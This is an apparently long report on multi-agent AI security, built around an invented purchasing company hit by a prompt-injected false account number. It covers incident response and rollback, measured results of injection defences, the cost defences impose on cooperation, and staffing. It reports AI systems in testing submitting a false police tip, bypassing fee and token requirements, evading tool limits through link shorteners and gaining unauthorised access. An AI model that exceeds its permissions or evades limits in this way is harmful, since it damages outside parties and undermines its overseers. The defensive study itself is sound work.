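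Published guidance differs on the first step after a failure. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls for forensic copies before containment, because measures such as resetting an agent's memory destroy evidence. Microsoft advises stopping ongoing harm first and investigating in parallel. Pausing an agent instead of deleting it largely resolves the conflict. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its task queue and taking a snapshot of its sandbox. These steps stop the agent from doing more harm and preserve its context and memory for the investigator.

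The table applies the whole sequence to the invented company.

| Step | What the company does | When the step is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the affected agents | Pauses the email agent, orchestrator and payments agent, and copies their contexts and queues | None of the three can call a tool |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels their keys and every token issued from those keys | The payment service and supplier register reject the old keys and tokens |
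| Find what they wrote or created | Searches for the false account number and everything based on it | A list shows every known copy, and every place nobody could search |
| Repair it | Restores the confirmed account number, deletes false notes and asks the bank to recall the payment | Every item on the list has a correction or a stated reason for having none |
| Test | Sends the same email to a copy of the repaired system | No money goes to an unconfirmed account, and ordinary purchases still work |
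| Restart | Brings agents back in stages, with payments last | The agents run for an agreed period without a recurrence |

Software outside the agents has to do the stopping, since the orchestrator may itself be following the attacker's instructions.

The company also has to decide how much to stop. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend an entire system unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident reaches. But stopping too little lets the damage continue. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers hidden instructions that stay dormant until triggered, recommends measures that work before anyone has found the cause, such as blocking outside connections, turning off automatic forwarding between agents and making shared storage read-only. Read-only storage prevents new false entries, but agents can still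 read the old ones, so the company should also pause any agent that uses the store. It can resume the research agent early if the traces show that the agent never received the false number.

### Why stopping the source is not enough

Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery". If the company deletes the supplier's email and resets the email agent, the false account number may still be in the supplier register, the notes file and the orchestrator's context.

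Restoring the register from a backup doesn't solve the problem either. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that returning a database to an earlier state leaves false information in the context of any agent that has already read it. That agent can then write the number back. A cleaned agent can also pick the number up again by synchronising with an uncleaned one. The company therefore has to clear contexts and stores together, before any agent resumes.

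*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what a rollback should cover: the original memory, summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, permissions, saved plans, shared files and anything the agents sent outside. A rollback can repair only the copies that someone has found, so the survey says anyone who claims a recovery should state which copies they repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach.

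Permissions can outlast the agent that granted them. In many systems, an agent puts tasks in a queue and other agents collect them later. *DelegateGuard* (2026) notes that one of these agents may start work after someone has cancelled the orchestrator's task. It proposes recording which permission came from which. Cancelling one permission then cancels every permission derived from it, and the software checks the whole chain before each action that moves data.

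This check comes too late for an action that a service has already accepted. If the payment service has queued a transfer, cancelling the payments agent's token may not stop it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) requires the system to handle such work separately, by letting it finish, blocking its effect or attaching it to a permission that is still valid. The company should block a suspicious transfer.

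Cancelling a whole chain also becomes harder when an agent has permissions from more than one source. Suppose the records agent also works for the company's accounting system. Cancelling its identity would stop legitimate accounting work, while cancelling only the orchestrator's key might leave the records agent's purchasing permissions in place. *VERA* (2026) argues that the system must be able to cancel one delegation and remove only the authority that depended on it. Existing methods mostly cancel credentials or identities, and A2A has no rule for this case.

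Agents that the orchestrator created are also left behind. Cai and colleagues showed with OpenClaw that a child agent keeps its copy of a malicious instruction after someone removes the instruction from the parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes, among earlier work, a heartbeat credential that can limit how long the child keeps its access. The credential works only while the parent keeps proving that it is still running. If each proof lasts one minute, the child loses access about a minute after the parent stops. The credential gives no protection while a compromised parent is still running, so someone has to stop the parent first.

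A rollback cannot undo effects outside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes an approach borrowed from databases that pairs each step of a job with a compensating action to counteract it. For example, the invented company could cancel the chair order and ask the bank to return the money. But the bank may refuse, and no action can make a leaked contract secret again. An employee should therefore approve any action that may be irreversible before an agent takes it.

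An attacker may also target the backups. *Compositional Threat Analysis* advises keeping backup credentials away from ordinary agents, preventing agents from deleting old backups in bulk, and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

### Testing the repair before restarting

The company should test whether money goes only to accounts an employee has confirmed, since that is the property it wants to protect. Finding no more copies of the false number is weaker evidence, because an agent may have reworded the note that contained it. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend turning the incident into a permanent test that the company repeats after later changes. As with any test of agents, the company needs more than one clean run before it can rely on the result.

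Software can do part of the repair. *PropGuard* (2026) finds the agent where harmful content entered, has a language model clean that agent's state and write a new response, then reruns the later agents from that response. This avoids correcting every later message by hand. But the model doing the repair has to read the contaminated state, which exposes it to the same harmful content.

*AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's working loop, so the response can begin at once. Its protection depends on well-designed rules and on the agent's reasoning, which an attacker may already have influenced. The invented company could pause an agent automatically but require a person to approve repairs to the supplier register.

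In July 2026, models could not yet handle a whole incident alone. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on copies of disks from ten compromised cloud computers, along with security alerts and scan results, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but had trouble finding intrusions that had set off no alert and writing complete repair plans. These were ordinary computers, without the shared memories and delegated permissions of a multi-agent system.

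There is little evidence on how well recovery works for agents. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* reviewed, only 27 dealt with recovery. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much information it lost, or how much time and computing it took. A company can measure these by planting a false entry in a test copy of its system and having staff remove it. The survey also suggests testing outdated facts, partly completed writes and repeated attempts to use expired permissions.

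When the tests pass, the agents can return to service in stages. The invented company might first let them read mail and compare prices, then place orders, and finally prepare payments, with closer monitoring at each stage.

### Comparing defences by what they control

Yang and colleagues group defences by what they control and ask five questions about each.

| Question | Identity and permissions | Who may influence whom | Detection and containment | Flow of information |
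|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which path does it target? | Entry to the system, and delegation | Message routing and manipulation of group decisions | Mostly spread, routing and group manipulation | Spread, leaks and delegation |
| What does it observe? | Who is asking, for what purpose and within what limits | Past behaviour, message signals and links between agents | Anything from one message to a full trace | Data moving between agents, and its labels |
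| What can it change? | Who takes part and what each agent may do | Links, and the weight of each agent's contribution | It can block or rewrite messages and isolate agents | What agents may share or store |
| What must be trustworthy? | Identities, and the context passed along at each handoff | Membership, and the assumed number of bad agents | The completeness and accuracy of the logs | The labels, and the software that every flow must pass through |
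| What can it recover? | It can cancel permissions, but perhaps not copies already passed on | It limits future influence but leaves past decisions in place | It stops further spread but doesn't undo earlier effects | It can repair stored data only if it can trace the copies |

Asking the first question helps avoid defending only one route. In the invented company, a check on messages to the payments agent would miss a false number that the agent reads from the supplier register. Yang and colleagues say that a claim that a defence works has to cover every route to the harmful result, and that blocking one step doesn't show that every route is covered.

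Containment also depends on how early a harmful message is caught. SAIGuard, one of the systems reviewed, predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can block it before delivery. A monitor that detects the same message ten minutes later may also have to deal with notes, permissions and payments based on it.

Asking the fourth question, about trust, can reveal a weak point in the defence itself. A monitor that receives every message can detect patterns that a local check misses, but it also holds a lot of sensitive information. An attacker who controls it can hide an attack or isolate the wrong agents. In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in four other countries advise preventing agents from writing to the logs. Investigators can then rely on the record of a compromised agent's actions.

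A company that can't put strong protection everywhere has to decide where it is most needed. Yang and colleagues describe early work that ranks the links between agents by their importance to security. The invented company would probably start with the link from the orchestrator to the payments agent and the right to edit the register.

### Four defences on one test system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured four defences separately and together. Their test system had six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of prompt injection, with 50 different texts for each. Three types arrived through user input, four through tool results and four through messages between agents, while three manipulated the orchestrator's coordination. They counted an attempt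 as successful if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted role, even if no harm followed.

With only warnings in the agents' prompts, 31.2% of attempts succeeded, and four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one type. Paul and Nandy then added these defences:

- **Signed messages with provenance.** Each message carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it.
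- **Boundary checks.** Software checks the format and length of text entering or leaving an agent, and a small classifier looks for instructions.
- **Tools limited by role.** The infrastructure rejects calls to tools that an agent's role doesn't include.
- **Anomaly detection.** A separate monitoring agent compares messages with the expected pattern of communication.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column averages the four categories, weighted by the number of attack types in each.

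| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
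| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy give the combined rate as 4.2%, but their category results average 3.2%, and they don't explain the difference. Either figure is a large improvement on 31.2%.

No single defence worked well against every kind of attack, and combining them worked much better than using any one alone. Limiting tools by role had the smallest average effect. It stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but an agent can also do harm without a forbidden tool, for example by passing on a false approval.

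The result for signed messages is harder to interpret because Paul and Nandy tested signatures and provenance records together. The drop from 31% to 2.8% doesn't show how much either contributed, and signatures alone can't stop a genuine agent from passing on harmful text.

Even 4.2% leaves a persistent attacker with a good chance. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is

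1 − (1 − 0.042)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.88

At 3.2%, the probability is still 80%. Without the defences, an attacker would need only about six attempts for a similar chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and a defender who notices the failures can block the sender. If the company cut off the attacker after five attempts, the attacker's chance of success at 4.2% would be about 19%, so failed attempts are worth an alert too.

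The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, an increase of 4.7%. The boundary classifier wrongly flagged harmless text 2.3% of the time. If that rate applies independently to each of the job's 15 messages, about 30% of jobs would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how well the protected system did its ordinary work.

The results come from one system with a fixed set of agents, run on three models from 2024. The published rates are the highest seen with any of the three. The researchers reworked failed attack texts to get past the agents' prompts but tested the new defences with a fixed set of texts, so the comparison may favour the defences. Paul and Nandy expect attackers who adapt to do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

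### What defences cost in cooperation

A defence can also make agents less willing to work together. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated research laboratory with seven agents. They sent a harmful instruction to one agent and recorded whether the group eventually carried it out. They ran the test 36 times for each combination of a defence and one of five OpenAI models.

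Two defences added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract their spread. The other two defences, which the researchers call vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered only refusing the message, while in the active one it also remembered warning the other agents.

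In a separate test, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how often they complied.

| Defence | Runs without the harmful result | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active instructions and the active vaccine differed by only 2.2 points on security, which could easily be chance, but agents with the instructions refused far more harmless requests than agents with the vaccine. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented the harmful result in every run but cut the acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. A purchasing agent that behaved this way might reject a supplier's reasonable request to split a delivery over two days.

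The vaccines show that better security doesn't always reduce cooperation, but they didn't work reliably for every model. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which produced the harmful result in half of its runs with or without the vaccine. The instructions appeared to make GPT-3.5 Turbo both less secure and less cooperative.

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. They used 12 attack texts in one type of system, and the models are now old. The loss of cooperation may therefore be quite different today, and a company has to measure it on its own work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists secure coordination without a loss of efficiency as an open problem.

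### Better-trained models or limits outside the model

The main argument for relying on better-trained models is that fixed rules can't anticipate every harmful action. For example, a genuine supplier's email might persuade the invented company's agents to buy overpriced chairs. The account is confirmed, the amount is within budget and every agent stays within its permissions. Only a judgement about the email and the price could prevent the purchase.

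Switching to a better model can also make a large difference, and it doesn't require a company to write a rule for each kind of attack. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed very few of the harmful tasks, regardless of how the agents were arranged.

But good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 did worse on the desktop tasks in the same study. In the UK AISI investigation, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project even in replays where it could correctly answer that the attack would harm a real person. Training also can't repair the software around a model, such as the OpenClaw framework, whose failures Cai and colleagues reproduced with several companies' models.

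Their remedy is to fix each child agent's permissions when it is created and have ordinary software check them before every tool call. The guarantee then depends on correct permissions and on every call passing through the check, rather than on the model's judgement. Paul and Nandy's results are consistent with this, since limiting tools by role stopped all the forbidden tool calls they observed but left many other attacks unaffected. They published only the highest rate among their three models, so readers can't tell how much a better model would have added.

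The choice of safeguard should depend on the action. The rule "Pay only confirmed accounts" is easy to state and costly to break, so the payment service should enforce it. Judging whether a quote is reasonable requires understanding what it means, so a capable model and an attentive employee are more useful for that.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend both training agents on simulated attacks and setting constraints that agents can't override. Until security methods mature, they want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. If the invented company followed this advice, its payments agent would only prepare payments, and an employee would send them.

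## The skills the work demands and how to obtain them

Having an employee make the final payment protects the fictional purchasing company only if someone can also review the company's tools, read its traces and repair its records. This work draws on six skills that are usually split among different jobs.

### What each skill involves

The work requires identity and access management, which means deciding what each person or program may do and enforcing those decisions. It also requires distributed-systems debugging, which means finding faults in software whose parts run separately and communicate by sending messages.

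| Skill and task | What the person must be able to do | How competence shows | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application security, for tools | Find where a stranger's text can reach a command, a file or a web address | Notices that one tool fetches only approved sites while another on the same server fetches any site | The company approves a server on the strength of its description |
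| Identity and access management, for delegation | Work out whose permissions each request carries, and limit them to one job | Cancels one agent's access, proves that its old tokens fail and keeps the other agents working | An employee gets an agent to do something the employee may not do |
| Distributed-systems debugging, for traces | Reconstruct what each agent read, wrote and relied on | Follows a wrong account number back to its source and says which records are missing | The team corrects the agent that paid and leaves the cause in place |
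| Knowledge of model behaviour, for prompt injection | Judge which text a model may obey, and write new attacks for a test | Rewords a failed attack, and checks whether the agent resisted it or never read it | Old attack texts fail, and the team concludes that the system is safe |
| Experimental statistics, for tests | Choose the baseline, the unit counted and the number of runs before testing | Reports counts and intervals, and doesn't treat a difference of two tasks as proof | The company picks a design that was merely lucky |
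| Incident response, for repair | Stop the agents, keep the evidence, find every copy and tell the people affected | Completes a rehearsal on a test copy, including the call to the bank | A restart destroys the evidence, or the false number comes back |

An employer can test for most of these skills with a short exercise. For debugging, the invented company could give a candidate the trace of a failed purchase with the agents' inputs removed. A strong candidate will point out that the trace can't show whether the orchestrator still had the account number in its context, and will ask for the missing inputs instead of naming a culprit as a weak candidate would.

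To test statistics, the company could tell the candidate that 20 attack attempts have failed and ask whether the system is safe. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row. The candidate should be able to work out that 59 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Detection and the false police tip

Incident response can't start until someone notices the incident. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip about a sighting that never happened. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

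Detection therefore took 72 days and reporting took another nine. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Faster notification would have saved at most nine days, because Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72.

The tip did little harm, but that wasn't Anthropic's doing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic called. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached them. A company therefore can't count on the recipient of an agent's mistake to notice it first.

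Several of the six skills could have helped. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Someone who knew how models behave might have spotted that gap before the run. An access specialist could have used ordinary software to block all form submissions.

Someone with detection skills could have looked for the form submission itself. A browser usually submits a form with a different type of request from the one that loads a page, so a log of outgoing requests can reveal likely submissions without anyone having to guess the model's intentions. Many harmless searches use that type of request too, so the skill lies in narrowing the list until it is short enough for a person to read, perhaps by starting with sites that belong to the police, courts and banks.

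Anthropic's search order probably added to the delay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic later added tests in which it had deliberately allowed access, and it looked for severe incidents before minor ones. That order was reasonable, but it meant Anthropic would reach a run like the one in Philadelphia late.

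Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. It calls the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. Rijo points out that it omits the number of incidents found and transcripts reviewed, so readers can't tell whether 72 days was typical. The Philadelphia case involved one model doing small tasks, so it doesn't show whether several agents would have been harder to watch.

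Anthropic's July search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a more serious case of unauthorised access from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across the transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A complete list of the test environments and their logs might have exposed the gap in the search sooner, and making one takes no knowledge of AI.

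The invented company can detect its most costly failure with a simple program that compares each day's payments with the accounts employees have confirmed. It would catch a wrong payment within a day if a named person reads the alert and knows what to do next.

### What the workforce surveys measure

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 consistently report that security teams lack skills, although their questions are mostly about security in general. The largest is *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) by ISC2, a professional association that certifies security staff. It surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers from four world regions. Respondents in both 2024 and 2025 said critical skills mattered more than extra staff, so the 2025 study doesn't estimate how many workers the field lacks.

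ISC2 (2025) also found that 95% of respondents had at least one skill need, 59% had a critical or significant one, and 88% had experienced at least one significant security consequence of a skills shortage.

SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result from about 1,000 respondents. Sixty per cent of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills for current threats, and 27 per cent reported breaches they attributed directly to skills gaps.

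In a smaller survey, ISC2 (2026) asked 856 professionals how AI is changing security jobs. Of these, 62% did not believe that AI had reduced the need for basic security skills, while 26% believed it had. About four in five said it was very important to determine when to trust an AI system's output and to know when to override its decisions.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Evidence about multi-agent skills |
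|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, 2025 | 16,029 | Security work in general | None in these figures |
| SANS Institute, 2026 | About 1,000 | Skills in security teams, including AI | None in these figures |
| ISC2, 2026 | 856 | AI's effect on security jobs | None in these figures |

These percentages come from large samples, but they may still be biased. If the 856 respondents were a random sample, the 62% figure would be accurate to within about three points. But people who answer a professional survey may differ from those who don't, and a respondent who blames a breach on missing skills may be wrong about the cause. SANS sells security training and ISC2 sells certification, so both gain when employers worry about skills.

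There is much less evidence about multi-agent work, and it comes from people doing that work. The experts who labelled the Who&When runs were often unsure of their first answers, and most of the relevant studies in the audit by Yang and colleagues left out a single-agent comparison. These results suggest that the work is difficult even for specialists, but they don't show how many employers need such specialists or how many specialists are available.

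A certificate in general security or AI security has the same limitation as the surveys. It can show that a candidate has studied the subject, but an employer still has to find out whether the candidate can trace a false account number through five agents, which the exercises above test directly.

### A new specialism or ordinary security

An employer has to decide whether to hire AI security specialists or train its existing security staff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had to answer a similar question for its NICE framework, a common vocabulary for describing cybersecurity jobs. The framework lists work roles, the tasks in each, and the knowledge and skills those tasks require.

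NIST made AI security a competency area rather than a separate job. NIST (2024) defines a competency area as a cluster of knowledge and skill statements that can apply across work roles, so a software tester, a network administrator and an investigator might all need AI security skills. An earlier version of NIST's framework, quoted by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes the area as securing AI against attacks, containing it where people use it, and reducing the threat when the AI or its users have malicious intent.

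At first the framework's competency areas had only titles, identifiers and descriptions. An update dated 3 December 2025 in NIST's *NICE Framework Change Logs* revised the description of AI security and, according to NIST, added the area's first published list of knowledge and skills. The next update, in April 2026, added a work role for managing supply chain risk. That role isn't specific to AI, but someone who holds it could also review the companies behind an agent's tools.

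NIST has taken the same approach to risk management. SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025) describes a draft that fits AI into the six functions of NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft's three focus areas are securing the parts of AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI (NIST, 2025).

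Real incidents support this view more strongly than the way NIST files its documents does. Google's MCP Toolbox had a server-side request forgery flaw, a type of flaw that long predates language models. Several of Anthropic's test incidents began with an ordinary network error. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. An engineer who knew nothing about language models could have found either problem.

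The case for a new specialism is that an application security engineer would miss some of the problems in multi-agent systems. Conventional security testing often looks for a flaw that the developer can remove. A prompt injection attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so the tester has to estimate how often it succeeds and decide whether the company can accept that rate. A good application security engineer who ran only older injection templates would also have approved the systems that Triedman and colleagues hijacked.

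NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* also leaves room for this view. It calls the competency area's contents "broad, basic," and a basic list that applies to everyone is compatible with a few people knowing much more. It also says that work roles may need to change or new ones may be necessary.

Most companies would do better to train experienced security staff and bring in a specialist for model behaviour than to set up a separate AI security team. Four of the six skills (application security, access management, debugging and incident response) existed before language models, and staff who have them need only new examples. Statistics also predates language models, though security teams may have had little reason to use it. A separate team would also have little effect if it could test the agents but had no authority over the payment service, where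 the most reliable control belongs.

This advice applies less to a company that develops its own models or lets agents from other companies join its system. Such a company meets new kinds of failure more often, and it may have enough work for several specialists.

### How much of the work AI can do

AI already reads far more traces than people could. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken one person about 85 years at one minute per transcript and 1,800 working hours a year.

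The scan found all four known incidents again, but with so few incidents, its true detection rate for such cases could be as low as 51% by the Wilson interval. All four also took place in tests built by the same partner, so the scan may do worse on incidents that look different.

AI can also intervene while an agent is still working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models. The monitors found several mistakes in the setup of test environments, none of which had compromised outside systems.

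According to Rijo, Anthropic reports that its new tools blocked every case in the October report. Its engineers already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show whether the tools would block new ones. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm the tools were reliable, which suggests it didn't consider this result enough evidence.

In testing, AI is most useful for producing many attempts with little effort, as when Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model develop their messages. Models can also score the results, although people still have to check the scores. A person has to define what counts as harm before either step is useful. If the invented company defined harm as an agent repeating a false account number, an AI tester could report hundreds of successes even though no payment was lost.

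Models are further behind at repair. In the *SecRespond* tests, no model fully detected and repaired the damage on any computer, and automated tools for finding the cause of a failure are still unreliable. Models may improve quickly, so a company should repeat such tests on past incidents of its own where it already knows the right answer. It can let a model suggest repairs long before it lets one edit the supplier register.

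Security professionals don't report a clear drop in time spent on hands-on work so far. In ISC2's 2026 survey of 856 respondents, 35% spent less time on it, 32% spent more and 33% saw no change. The gap between 35% and 32% could be due to chance. Some respondents may be finding more problems in the same number of hours, though.

An AI reviewer may also share the weakness that caused a failure if it is the same model, as when Claude reviews Claude's transcripts. A company that uses one model both to do the work and to review it should have a person read a random sample of the traces the reviewer passed. Even if 300 such traces contain no missed failures, the true share could be as high as 1.3%, or about 130 missed failures a year for a company with 10,000 annual runs.

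### Staffing the invented company

Suppose three people at the invented company can help: a software developer who built the agents, an IT administrator who manages staff accounts and backups, and a purchasing manager who knows the suppliers. The purchasing manager has none of the six skills, but can recognise an implausible order and decide which payments would count as harmful in a test.

| Skill | What the company has | How it fills the gap |
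|---|---|---|
| Application security | The developer can write code but has never reviewed any for security | Hires an outside reviewer before launch |
| Identity and access management | The administrator manages employees' accounts | Trains the administrator to issue and cancel agents' tokens |
| Distributed-systems debugging | The developer understands how the agents exchange messages | Has the developer practise on traces with planted faults |
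| Knowledge of model behaviour | Nobody | Adds a security engineer with experience of language models |
| Experimental statistics | Nobody | Pays a statistician to check the test plan and write the analysis program |
| Incident response | The administrator has dealt with stolen laptops and restored backups | Extends the existing plan to agents and rehearses it |

The engineer is the only permanent addition. The company needs this skill all year because a new model or a reworded attack can make last month's tests out of date. The engineer should also keep the list of 16 source-to-action pairs, because an attack may need both permissions, which the administrator sees, and messages, which the developer sees. Someone other than the developer should run the tests, because people tend to overlook the assumptions in their own designs.

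The statistician's and the outside reviewer's work has a clear end. The statistician can decide how many runs to do and write a program for the engineer to reuse. The reviewer can examine all eight tools in a copy of the system. To check the reviewer's work, the company could plant a known fault in that copy, such as a tool that fetches any web address it receives. The contract should require the reviewer to hand over every test in a form the company can rerun, with the number of attempts and the result that counted as success.

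A single review goes out of date when the company adds a tool, changes a permission or installs a major update. The engineer can rerun the reviewer's tests after each change and call the reviewer back when a change opens a route of attack that those tests don't cover.

Reading failed runs could overwhelm a team this small. If 5% of the 5,000 runs in the test plan failed, the company would have 250 traces to read. At 27 minutes each, the average for the Who&When experts, reading them all would take about 112 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. The company could begin with a random sample of 50, which would take about 22 hours. In the study of 3,211 failed runs described earlier, a sample of that size was enough to include every broad type of failure. A second person should read the traces that the first is unsure about, which would be eight to 15 of the 50 if the first reader has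 doubts as often as the Who&When experts did. An AI tool can suggest where to start in each trace, as long as the reader also looks at other parts of it.

Existing staff can also build these skills by working full time on security for a while. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned whole teams to security, and that each had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. The invented company could take its developer off other projects until the agents' traces are complete, the supplier register rejects unconfirmed accounts and a second person can replay a failed purchase. Such criteria tie the training to improvements in the system, which a fixed number of course days might not produce.

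Rehearsals show whether the arrangement works. Every three months, on a day when the developer is away, the engineer could plant a false account number in the test copy without telling the others. The company would record how long they took to notice the number, stop the agents and find every copy of it. The rehearsal could reveal gaps that a certificate would not, such as an administrator who can't stop the payments agent without calling the developer.

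If the company can't afford the engineer, it should keep the payments agent to preparing payments, which needs less expert supervision than sending them.
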